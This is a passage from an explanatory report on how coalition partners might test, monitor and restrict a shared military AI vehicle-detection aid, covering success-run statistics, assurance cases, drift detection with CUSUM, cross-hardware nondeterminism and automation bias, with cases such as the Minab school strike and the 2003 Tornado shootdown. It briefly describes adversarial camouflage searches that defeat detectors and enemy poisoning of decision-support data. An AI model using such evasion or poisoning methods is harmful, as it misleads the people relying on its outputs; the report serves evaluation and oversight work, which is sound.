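The rule applies to what *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) calls a success run, a series of independent tests without failure. Pictures from a single flight aren't independent. Suppose a drone films a parked truck for ten seconds, and the invented aid finds the truck in all 300 frames. Those frames are much closer to one trial than to the 299 needed to support 99 percent reliability, because the truck, the light and the angle hardly changed. An aid that found the truck in the first frame was almost certain to find it in the rest. One success supports a reliability of only 5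 percent.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for results that come in clusters:

Effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of pictures, m is the number per flight, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same flight, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If B has 300 vehicle pictures from ten flights and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 19 independent trials, too few to support a claim of even 90 percent. The same number of pictures from 30 flights would be equivalent to about 55. B should therefore ask how many flights, days and vehicles a test covered before asking how many pictures it used.

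Each operating condition also needs its own sample. Testing 29 independent vehicles in each of the invented case's 480 combinations of terrain, weather, sensor and vehicle would take 13,920 vehicles. Even then, about 24 of the 480 claims could be false, because each has up to a 5 percent chance of error.

Engineers usually avoid this expense by testing a few well-spaced conditions and estimating the rest. That works for an aircraft because its performance mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that no comparable theory predicts where a machine-learning model will fail. The failures may be scattered among conditions the model handles well, so traditional test designs tend to make such models look more predictable than they are.

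Random trials also poorly predict how a system will perform against an enemy who looks for its weaknesses. If one camouflage pattern in 10,000 hides a truck from the invented aid, a test of 299 randomly chosen patterns has a 97 percent chance of missing that pattern, but an enemy who found it could paint it on every truck.

### From held-out pictures to supervised use

No single test deals with all these problems, so testers usually build up evidence in stages. Developers begin with held-out data, which the model never sees during training. According to the Department of Defense, they typically set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data and can reserve part of it for outside testers. Testing on held-out data is an easy way to count misses and false alarms, and it exposes a model that has memorised its training pictures. It can't show how the model will perform in a new place, because the held-out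 pictures usually share their sensors, terrain and labelling mistakes with the training pictures. If A divides its pictures at random, frames of the same truck may end up in both the training and held-out sets, so A should keep all the pictures from one flight in the same set.

Simulation lets testers try thousands of cases, including some that are too dangerous or complicated to stage. It can uncover unusual combinations of conditions that make a system fail, such as low sun on wet netting. But a model may react to details of a simulated picture that no person would notice, and the simulation may leave out something that matters in the real world. The guidebook calls for testers to compare simulated results with live ones, but live tests cover only a small part of the conditions of interest. Partners most need simulation for conditions that are hard to test live, and there they have few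 live results to check it against.

Field trials add real sensors, weather, radio links and tired operators. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, observes that technical measures may not correspond directly to operational performance. A detector can score well and still send its flags too late for anyone to use them. Since December 2024, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has set out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. But field trials are small. Testers can't learn much about rare failures from ten days in one desert, and friendly troops who play the enemy may not hide their vehicles as a real enemy would.

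In adversarial testing, testers search for failures by using each result to choose a next input that might lower the model's score further. For the invented aid, they might start with a netting pattern that cuts the confidence score from 95 percent to 80, then vary it until the flag disappears. They can find failures in hours that random tests would miss for years. This method doesn't show how often a failure would occur in ordinary use, and testers who find nothing may have searched in the wrong place. For some models, mathematicians can also calculate a limit on the worst error.

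Supervised use comes last. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a ten-level process from the European Defence Agency's TAID Working Group, recommends running a new model in shadow mode, alongside the existing one but without influencing decisions. In the invented case, B's analysts would search tiles as usual, then compare their finds with the aid's flags. This would show B how the aid handled real prevalence and a real enemy, but not which vehicles both the analysts and the aid missed, or how the analysts would behave once they depended on the flags.

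The working group also requires an analysis of the risks in untested scenarios. This may be the most useful page in the file for a coalition, because it shows B's commander which scenarios the evidence does not cover.

### An assurance case for the invented aid

B now has reports from different tests, and someone has to judge whether together they justify relying on the aid. An assurance case does this with a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. Kapusta and colleagues start from the broad claim that a system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Testers then break this claim into smaller ones they can check.

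In the invented case, B might want to claim that its analysts, using the aid by day in clear weather over open desert, find at least 80 percent of the military vehicles there. The argument could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded answers are right | Two analysts label each tile separately and a third settles disagreements | All three worked from the same blurred pictures |
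| The aid flags at least 92 percent of vehicles | It found 78 of 80 in the sealed test, each from a different flight | A had seen the tiles beforehand |
| Analysts accept at least 89 percent of correct flags | They accepted 85 of 90 in a desert trial | They had more time in the trial than they have in operations |
| The tests resemble B's operations | B compared sensors, seasons and vehicle types, then ran the aid in shadow mode for two weeks | The enemy starts to use netting |
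| B is running the version it tested | The fingerprints match | Someone changed the decision threshold in a separate settings file |

The two percentages are lower bounds, and multiplying them gives 82 percent, just enough for the main claim. But each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so B can be only 90 percent confident that both hold.

Other parts of the argument have no confidence bound. For example, someone has to judge whether two weeks of shadow running resemble the next two months of war, and a neat table can make that judgement look firmer than it is. Whoever writes the case also chooses the evidence, and A has an obvious reason to keep the last column short, so B should fill it in.

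### Published frameworks and readiness levels

Kapusta and colleagues propose a three-phase process for the Pentagon. In the first phase, developers describe the mission and the system, define the claims, and decide what evidence would support them and who must accept it. In the second, they test the system, fix the problems they find, test again and submit the assurance case for approval. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in use, staff monitor the system, control changes, investigate incidents and reassess it at regular intervals.

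The framework is attractive mainly because it brings separate reviews together. Otherwise, a cybersecurity team may look for ordinary software vulnerabilities without trying doctored pictures, while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts without considering that a doctored picture could make it swerve. The robot can then pass both reviews with the danger still present. By design, the framework sets no required level of performance or acceptable risk, so A and B could both follow it and still disagree about how many missed vehicles are too many.

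Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, start from a scale that the Pentagon already uses. Technology readiness levels run from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when a system has proved itself in operations. A detector could reach level 7 with a prototype demonstrated in the field and still fail on pictures unlike those it learned from. The proposed AI readiness framework therefore adds five criteria:

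- Alignment: the system's behaviour stays within the commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: test results across varied conditions support the claims about its performance.
- Governance: named people oversee the system, control its versions and can shut it down.
- Data readiness: the training and test data cover the intended mission.
- Human readiness: users know the system's limits and have procedures for working with it.

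Each criterion must be met separately, so a high test score can't make up for untrained operators. A drone's vision model trained only on summer pictures would get a low data rating for winter operations, however well it scored in summer tests. But the criteria have no numerical thresholds yet, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure alignment as precisely as sensitivity.

Neither paper reports a trial of its complete framework. Kapusta and colleagues say theirs needs more detail before it can be used in practice. Browne and Bailey claim to demonstrate that their framework is feasible, but they argue only that suitable tools exist, and they recommend pilot programmes. Many parts of the frameworks, such as held-out tests, safety reviews and operator training, are already routine, but it remains unproven that combining them in these ways leads to better decisions about which systems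 to field. When the Department of Defense issued its guidebook in February 2025, the US armed services had published no procedures for validating machine-learning models.

### The dispute over speed

Thorough testing takes time that a force at war may not have. Suppose the invented coalition can make five test flights a day, each an independent trial. It would need six days for the 29 trials that support 90 percent reliability, 60 days for the 299 that support 99 percent, and about 20 months for the 2,995 that support 99.9 percent. The Pentagon aims to adopt new models within 30 days of release, which would leave time for 150 trials, enough to support 98 percent if none failed. A would probably have replaced the model long before anyone could show that it was 99.9 percent reliable.

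Delay can also cause harm. If B's analysts have time to check only a tenth of the tiles, each day without the aid leaves about 80 vehicles undiscovered that it would have flagged, and some of them may be firing at B's soldiers. Kapusta and colleagues add that some testing time is wasted because developers repeat tests and rewrite reports for offices that don't share results. CNAS's 2025 report recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, since a failure in an uncrewed vehicle poses a different risk to life than one in a crewed vehicle.

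CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices proposed by American, Indian, European and Chinese experts after nearly two years of talks. Until states have more experience with military AI, the experts want governments to follow the precautionary principle and pause to review a new system when its effects are unknown or disputed. They also want testers to identify and fix hazards before a system moves to a new setting. Browne and Bailey accept that a model may need thousands of simulated sorties, but think the delay is worthwhile because failure in combat can have such severe consequences.

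The cautious side is right that a system's undiscovered failures remain even when a war is urgent. Patriot's crews discovered one in combat. But the precautionary principle gives little guidance when waiting is also dangerous, and it treats the decision as a choice between using a system and not using it. The aid can be useful long before it is safe to depend on, because an analyst who looks at flagged tiles first and then searches as usual loses little if the flags are wrong.

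### Widening use in stages

Staged reliance takes advantage of this by permitting low-risk uses early and riskier ones as evidence accumulates. The invented nation B could set these stages for each terrain separately:

| Stage | What analysts may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Search as before, and see the flags only afterwards | A's held-out results and simulations |
| Cue | Look at flagged tiles first, then search as before | A sealed test that supports at least 80 percent sensitivity |
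| Filter | Check the flags and only a sample of the other tiles | A sealed test that supports at least 90 percent, similar results in shadow mode, and an adversarial test that finds no cheap way to hide a vehicle |
| Nominate | Propose a target on the basis of a flag and one independent source | 299 independent trials in which analysts never mistake a civilian or allied vehicle for an enemy one |

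The aid's sealed test result in the desert has a lower bound of 92 percent, which is high enough for it to act as a filter there. Under trees the lower bound is 39 percent, so the aid stays in shadow mode. B's soldiers get some benefit within days, and the coalition doesn't have to assume that the desert results apply to a forest.

As analysts rely more on the aid, they collect less evidence about its misses. In the cue stage they still search other tiles and may find vehicles that the aid failed to flag. In the filter stage, about ten missed vehicles lie among 9,712 unflagged tiles, so analysts who checked a sample of 500 a day would find one every two days on average. B should keep searching at least one small area completely, even after testing has justified wider use of the aid.

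Commanders will also want to skip stages. Browne and Bailey would allow a system that only partly meets one criterion to be deployed for an urgent need, if decision-makers know about the shortfall and act to reduce the risk. That is reasonable, but temporary permission tends to become permanent unless someone is required to review it. A waiver should record the missing evidence, the person who accepted the risk and the date the permission expires.

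Permitted uses should narrow again when the system changes. Under the TAID Working Group's process, any change to a deployed version sends it back at least to level 7, where engineers integrate it with other military systems and test the result. B could return each new version of the aid to shadow mode. Retesting should be faster than the first round because the test program and the neutral site already exist, though B may need fresh tiles.

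## How much drift to tolerate and how to detect it

B can plan a retest whenever A announces a new version of the hypothetical detection aid. But the aid can get worse without a software change, for example when snow falls, the enemy repaints its trucks or a barracks becomes a school. Drift is any change in the world, the data or the system after testing that alters performance. The partners therefore have to agree on a drift tolerance, which is how far performance may fall below its tested level before they restrict or stop use. They also need a way to detect when it has fallen that far.

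### Where drift comes from

The most familiar cause of drift is a change in the inputs, such as the snow in Ukraine that made Maven's models fail. A new camera, a lower sun or a different altitude can have a similar effect, even though what counts as a tank has not changed.

The correct label for a picture can change even when the picture looks the same, which statisticians call concept drift. Suppose the enemy in the invented case takes over farmers' lorries to carry ammunition. A tile showing a lorry looks as it did last month, but the correct label is now "military vehicle". Comparing old pictures with new ones won't reveal this kind of drift.

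An enemy can also cause drift on purpose. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) cites Radio Free Europe interviews about Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes and swirls. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas, said the paint makes the trucks look unlike the images the drones' models learned from. Developers can retrain a model on pictures of striped trucks, but Russia can then change the pattern.

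Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that opponents may corrupt the information behind decision-support systems with synthetic images or forged documents. Systems that mix secret intelligence with open sources are more exposed to this, and they can mislead people even without sabotage. According to the article, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

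The system itself can change too. Retraining the invented aid on snow might make it worse in the desert, and A controls when updates arrive. Updates can come quickly, as in a trial by AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, where engineers retrained models during flight. Even without an update, a model may behave differently when an ally installs it on other hardware or alongside other software.

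### Stale data and the school in Minab

Decision-support systems also depend on reference data, such as lists of what each building is for. This data can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The worst recent example is probably the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Death counts vary, but Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

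According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, satellite pictures show that the school and a Revolutionary Guard base shared one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A record that still described the school as part of the base in 2026 was about ten years out of date.

Accounts of how such a record led to the strike are still allegations. People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, cited in a Bloomberg investigation relayed by Free Press Journal, said the main targeting database still listed the site as military because an analyst who noticed changes in 2019 had recorded them in a separate system. They also said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. CNN's sources, cited by Straight Arrow News, said the targeting systems did warn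 that some records needed review, but senior commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway to save time.

US officials neither confirmed nor denied CNN's account. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* appeared. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and told Bloomberg there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

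Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report isn't binding, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* says Washington denies its claims. The finding concerns the lawfulness of the attack and doesn't settle which database, program or officer was at fault.

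If the anonymous accounts are right, a better image-recognition score would not have prevented the strike, because the error was in a record about the building. The accounts suggest different remedies. If the analyst's note never reached the targeting database, the Pentagon needs to connect its systems. If commanders saw warnings and went ahead, better detection would not have helped without a rule that a stale record blocks a strike. Zee News reports that Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these tools have already found some anomalies. Nobody has published how many stale records the tools miss.

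A coalition could give each site's record an expiry date. Once the date passed, the site would drop off the target list until an analyst had checked a new picture of it.

### Evidence on battlefield decay

There seems to be no public figure for how fast battlefield models lose accuracy. The reports about Russia's striped trucks don't give detection rates from before and after the painting. Maven's measured fall to between 10 and 30 percent in Ukraine shows what happened when the models moved to a new place, not how quickly a model decays once it has adapted.

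Indirect evidence suggests that models lose accuracy quickly. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, which lets them retrain quickly as conditions change, and that target-recognition models need a continuous supply of new data to stay accurate. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a research group in Washington, notes that drones with machine learning still need people to modify and train their models for new environments. This work would hardly be necessary if models stayed accurate for years, but neither source shows whether they stay accurate for weeks or months.

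Ukraine's defence ministry says AI trained on its Avengers Labs platform detects 70 percent of enemy targets in drone video in real time, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs*. The platform holds five million labelled frames, and the ministry constantly adds more. If each version of the model lost ten points in a month and its replacement restored them, the ministry could report about the same figure all year, so a steady average can't show how quickly any one version goes out of date.

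Allies may learn of changes late. War on the Rocks reports that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to the platform. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, adds that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay to protect troops still fighting. That is a good reason, but the delay means a British model could encounter a new paint pattern before its developers have seen a picture of it. There is no published rate of decay, so a coalition has to measure it for itself.

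### Why identical models can behave differently on allied machines

Suppose nation C in the invented case installs the exact file that A tested, with a matching fingerprint, on its own computers. C may still get different answers because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and does the same when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A large model does billions of such sums, and the software chooses an order that suits the chip and the amount of work waiting.

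These tiny differences matter most for language models, which write by scoring possible next words or word fragments, called tokens. At a setting called temperature zero, the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should produce identical text. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one large model 1,000 times. Its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a different answer isn't necessarily an error.

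The cause was the load on the server. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which numbers are added, so other people's requests can alter the answer to yours. The researchers rewrote the calculations to use the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. A military staff could probably accept that delay for a planning aid. But the fix doesn't guarantee matching answers on different chips or software versions, and allies with different computers would need that guarantee.

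Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small language models on three types of Nvidia chip with identical software. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least two of the chips on 31 to 100 percent of the problems. One reason is that near ties between possible next tokens are common. At about 1 percent of positions, the top token was at most about 10 percent more likely than the runner-up, so a 1,000-token plan would contain about ten places where a small rounding difference might change the wording.

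Accuracy can vary as well as wording. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12. But the competition has only 30 problems, and on a test of 500 problems the standard deviation was about 1 point. B might therefore find that A's average score holds on B's own computers, even though a particular request still produces a different plan.

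More precise arithmetic removes nearly all the variation. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of the largest calculations across chips. All three chips then produced the same text for every problem in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and for all but one problem in the twelfth. The team has not shown that this works on chips from other manufacturers.

Rounding affects the invented detection aid less than the planning aid. The detection aid gives each tile one score, so rounding matters only for tiles that score almost exactly at the decision threshold. Differences in how each nation's software resizes or compresses pictures before the model receives them could easily matter more.

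Timing can also change a decision. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an opinion article from October 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which two allied machines must verify a sensor track before recommending its release. One gets the verification in time. The other is busier or has slowed down to avoid overheating, so it hits a time limit and follows a fallback rule. A good rule would make the machine wait or ask a person, but a poorly designed one might let it pass on the unverified track.

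The article proposes that NATO and AUKUS test whether allied platforms behave equivalently. Testers would first record everything that could affect the result, including the model, numerical precision, chips, drivers, permissions and fallback rules. They would then replay the same mission inputs on each nation's hardware, first changing one stress at a time, such as processor load, power limits or how slowly another program replies, and then combining the stresses. Two machines could pass even if they used different wording or ranked two acceptable routes differently, but a machine would fail if a missed check gave it a permission it shouldn't have.

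That is a sensible standard, because word-for-word agreement would take a lot of work and wouldn't make a plan any better. The article also warns against treating agreement between machines as proof that they are right. It cites a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written programs on a million inputs and found that they failed together more often than expected by chance. If A's and B's machines run the same model, their agreement is even weaker evidence.

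For the invented detection aid, B and C could each run the same 10,000 tiles on their own computers and compare the flags with A's. If only a few flags near the threshold differed, A's test results would probably apply to their computers too. If 50 of A's 288 flags were missing from B's run, B would need to find the cause and repeat its sealed test on its own computer.

### Checks that reveal drift

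The Department of Defense guidebook supports continuous validation of learning systems after they enter service. For B, the quickest check is to compare the incoming pictures with those in the test, because nobody needs to know the right answers. B records simple properties of each tile, such as terrain, brightness, sensor and date, and compares this week's mix with the tested mix. Banks use a measure called the population stability index to make this kind of comparison for credit-scoring models:

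Index = sum over all categories of (share now − share in test) × ln(share now ÷ share in test)

Suppose the test tiles were 70 percent desert, 20 percent farmland and 10 percent forest, and this week's tiles are 40, 30 and 30 percent. The index is 0.43, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. B can tell from this that the forest figures now matter more, but not how many vehicles the aid is missing. The index would also be poor at detecting new camouflage, because even if the enemy painted every vehicle, only 100 of the 10,000 tiles would change.

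B can also watch the aid's confidence scores and how often analysts override it. If specificity is still 98 percent, analysts should reject about 200 flags a day, give or take about 14 if the false alarms are independent. A jump to nearly 400 would be obvious the same evening. A drop in sensitivity is much harder to detect this way. If the aid started missing ten more vehicles a day, total flags would fall from 288 to 278, which is within ordinary variation. Confidence scores may not help either, because a model can be confident and wrong about a picture unlike any in its training. Fewer overrides may also mean only that the analysts are tired.

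B's daily run of a fixed set of tiles helps separate a change in the system from a change in the world. If the results are steady while performance in the field falls, the cause is probably in the world. Testers also have to keep everything else the same. Cooper and colleagues found that one language model's standard instructions included the current date. When their tests ran over more than one day, the change of date alone produced different text on up to 37.6 percent of problems. This looked like a hardware fault until they held the date constant. A daily test of the planning aid could raise the same false alarm.

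Only confirmed outcomes measure sensitivity directly, and they have to come from a search that didn't start with the aid's flags. To confirm ten vehicles a day that way, B's analysts would have to search about 1,000 tiles by eye, which would take 20 hours at 72 seconds a tile. Patrols and other sensors could confirm some vehicles with less analyst time, but they might find mostly the ones that are easy to see.

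### Telling a real fall from bad luck

With ten confirmed vehicles a day, one bad day proves little. An aid with 90 percent sensitivity will miss three or more of ten about 7 percent of the time. The number of vehicles needed to detect a fall is roughly:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the tested sensitivity and p₁ is the lower level that B wants to detect. The constants give a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real fall of that size. For the invented aid the results are:

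| Sensitivity falls from 90 percent to | Extra vehicles missed each day | Confirmed vehicles needed | Days at ten a day | Extra vehicles missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 percent | 5 | 253 | 25 | About 125 |
| 80 percent | 10 | 69 | 7 | About 70 |
| 70 percent | 20 | 20 | 2 | About 40 |

The smallest fall does the most damage before B can detect it, because it goes unnoticed for so much longer.

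If B ran an ordinary test every day to save time, the risk of at least one false alarm would grow with each test. Suppose the aid hasn't changed, and each day's test uses new vehicles and has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. If B instead pooled all the results so far and tested the total each day, the risk would grow more slowly, but it would still grow. Officers who got a false alarm every few weeks would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

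A sequential test avoids this problem because its designers allow for repeated checking. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for checking factory output. B could use it like this:

1. Start the score at zero.
2. Subtract 1 for each confirmed vehicle that the aid flagged, but never let the score go below zero.
3. Add 6 for each confirmed vehicle that it missed.
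4. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 30.

The weights come from comparing 90 percent sensitivity with 80 percent. At 80 percent, a miss is twice as likely and a find is eight-ninths as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.69 and −0.12, which scale to weights of about 6 for a miss and −1 for a find. A typical day at 90 percent has nine finds and one miss, which lowers the score by 3, while a typical day at 80 percent has eight finds and two misses, which raises it by 4. The score can't go below zero, so old good results don't hide a new problem.

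If the results are independent and the aid hasn't changed, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 92 days. If sensitivity falls when the score is at zero, the alarm comes after an average of six days for a fall to 80 percent and 14 days for a fall to 85 percent. B could get a similar false-alarm rate from a daily rule that reacted to four or more misses out of ten, but that rule would take about eight days to detect the first fall and 20 to detect the second. The advantage is modest and requires only a running total. Vehicles from one convoy would weaken that advantage, because the aid would probably find or miss them together.

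### A tolerance for the invented aid

If the system's detection rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, it misses ten more vehicles in every hundred. This does little harm in the cue stage, when analysts still search as before, but in the filter stage most of those ten stay undetected.

B can enforce a tolerance of 10 points in about a week, but with a tolerance of 5 points it might take 25 days to discover a breach. If B's commander can't accept 85 percent sensitivity for that long, B could confirm 25 vehicles a day, which would cut the detection time to ten days but take 50 hours of analysts' work daily. Otherwise, B should plan from the start as though the aid's sensitivity were only 80 percent.

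Each terrain needs its own tolerance. In open desert, B would need 47 confirmed vehicles to detect a fall from the tested 97.5 percent to the filter stage's minimum of 90 percent. That would take about six days if eight of the ten daily confirmations came from there. Under trees, B would need 67 confirmed vehicles to detect a fall from 60 percent to 45 percent. With only two confirmations a day there, that would take more than a month, which is another reason to keep searching the forest by eye.

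False alarms need a separate limit. If specificity falls from 98 percent to 96, false alarms double from 198 a day to 396, and precision falls from 31 percent to 19. Checking the false alarms takes eight hours instead of four. If analysts still wrongly accept about 4 percent of them, wrong acceptances rise from eight a day to 16. B can detect this change within a day, so detection speed hardly limits its choice of limit. A tolerance of 2 points may be acceptable where a second source must support every target, but it is too generous where one analyst's approval can lead to a strike.

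How much drift B can tolerate depends on the task. B should set the limit at the largest fall in accuracy that its forces could bear for as long as B would take to detect it. If even a small fall would be intolerable and B couldn't detect it in time, B shouldn't rely on the aid for that task.

### A ladder of responses

CNN's account of Minab, if true, shows why the partners should settle their responses before an alarm. A commander in a hurry can always find a reason to treat a warning as advice. In the invented case, B could adopt these rules:

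| Step | Trigger | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | A new version, setting or machine, or an input mix far from the tested one | Tells A and C, and reruns the fixed tiles |
| Add checks | The CUSUM score reaches 15, or analysts reject more than 240 flags in a day | Searches twice as many tiles by eye and has a second analyst review the flags |
| Restrict | The score reaches 30, rejected flags average more than 350 over three days, or the enemy adopts new camouflage | Has analysts search every tile again in the affected terrain, or returns the aid to shadow mode there |
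| Revert | The fixed tiles give worse results after an update | Reinstalls the last version that passed B's tests |
| Withdraw | The aid's output contributes to a strike on civilians or allies, or nobody can establish which version is running | Stops using the aid and searches by eye |

The lower steps can have sensitive triggers because they require few resources. An unchanged aid would reach a score of 15 by chance about every 11 days, but one whose sensitivity had fallen to 80 percent would reach it in two or three days. Searching twice as many tiles also doubles the number of confirmed vehicles, so B finds out sooner whether the problem is real. The limit of 350 rejected flags is set below the 396 that a 2-point fall would produce, so that ordinary variation can't hide a breach.

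B can skip steps on the ladder, and the right step depends on the cause. If an update made the results on the fixed tiles worse, reverting should help. If those results are unchanged and the enemy has repainted its trucks, the old version will probably do no better than the new one, and B needs to restrict use until A has retrained the aid. Reverting requires a copy of the old version and the right to run it, which B should secure before it accepts an update.

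Withdrawing the aid would also mean missing more vehicles. Even at 80 percent sensitivity, the invented aid finds far more of them than analysts who have time to search only a tenth of the tiles. B should therefore withdraw the aid when its errors could kill the wrong people or when nobody can vouch for it, but not merely because its score has fallen.

Russia may have withdrawn AI guidance from its Lancet attack drones earlier in the war in Ukraine. Breaking Defense reports that the journalist David Hambling noticed that videos from the drones no longer showed the "target locked" message or the box around the target, which suggested that Russia had switched the guidance off. The evidence is thin, since the display could have changed for another reason.

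The partners also need a rule for restoring an aid after a restriction. Resetting the CUSUM score to zero isn't enough because it only discards the evidence. B could require A to explain the fall, then run a new sealed test with tiles from the conditions that caused it. If the cause was new camouflage, those tiles should show vehicles in the new paint.

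## How operators' reliance is measured and corrected

B can use a new sealed test to show that the hypothetical detection aid works again, but the test doesn't measure how its analysts will use the aid. An analyst who has watched the aid find nearly every tank in open desert may still skip unflagged tiles after her unit moves into a forest, where the aid misses 40 percent of vehicles.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Good performance by the machine can make these errors more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of them with consistently accurate automation than with automation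 whose accuracy varied.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice more reliable than one's own judgement, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

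### The Tornado shot down in March 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The Tornado had just begun its descent when the battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

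Patriot's computer classified a descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad. Its programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Identification then failed on both sides. The battery's equipment for the encrypted IFF mode was working, but the Tornado didn't respond, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

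The board also criticised the crew's training. The army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised against generic threats instead of learning to spot false alarms. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. The crew had a minute, which was long enough to doubt the symbol on their screen, but they had few ways to check it, so Razin and Alexander's judgement that Patriot crews had the time and means to stop the engagements seems a little harsh in this case.

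The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. Its full report is classified, but the public summary says that Patriot operated largely automatically. That suits a defence against heavy missile attacks, but in this campaign coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. With about 60 batteries in the field, Patriot may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could kill someone. The same problem of low prevalence causes the invented aid's many false alarms. The Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

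The Tornado's crew died because of a decision about reliance that neither they nor their government had made. They could not have known that the battery lacked the codes, and they followed the published route home, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriot batteries were. Afterwards, Britain could change its own aircraft and procedures, for example by making the cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure, but it could not rewrite Patriot's criteria or retrain American crews. On those points, the Ministry of Defence's published recommendations were only to send the Americans the full British report and ask British liaison officers to follow up on the American response.

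### Counting what people accept and reject

Testers can look for misplaced reliance before a war by comparing what operators accept with what they should have accepted. In the invented case, B's analysts treat the aid's 288 daily flags like this:

| | Flag is correct | Flag is false |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst accepts it | 85 | 8 |
| Analyst rejects it | 5 | 190 |

The analysts accept 94 percent of correct flags and 4 percent of false ones. B needs both rates, because an analyst who rejected everything would never accept a false flag. The difference between the rates, 90 percentage points, measures how well the analysts tell correct flags from false ones. An analyst who accepted flags at random would score about zero, whatever share she accepted.

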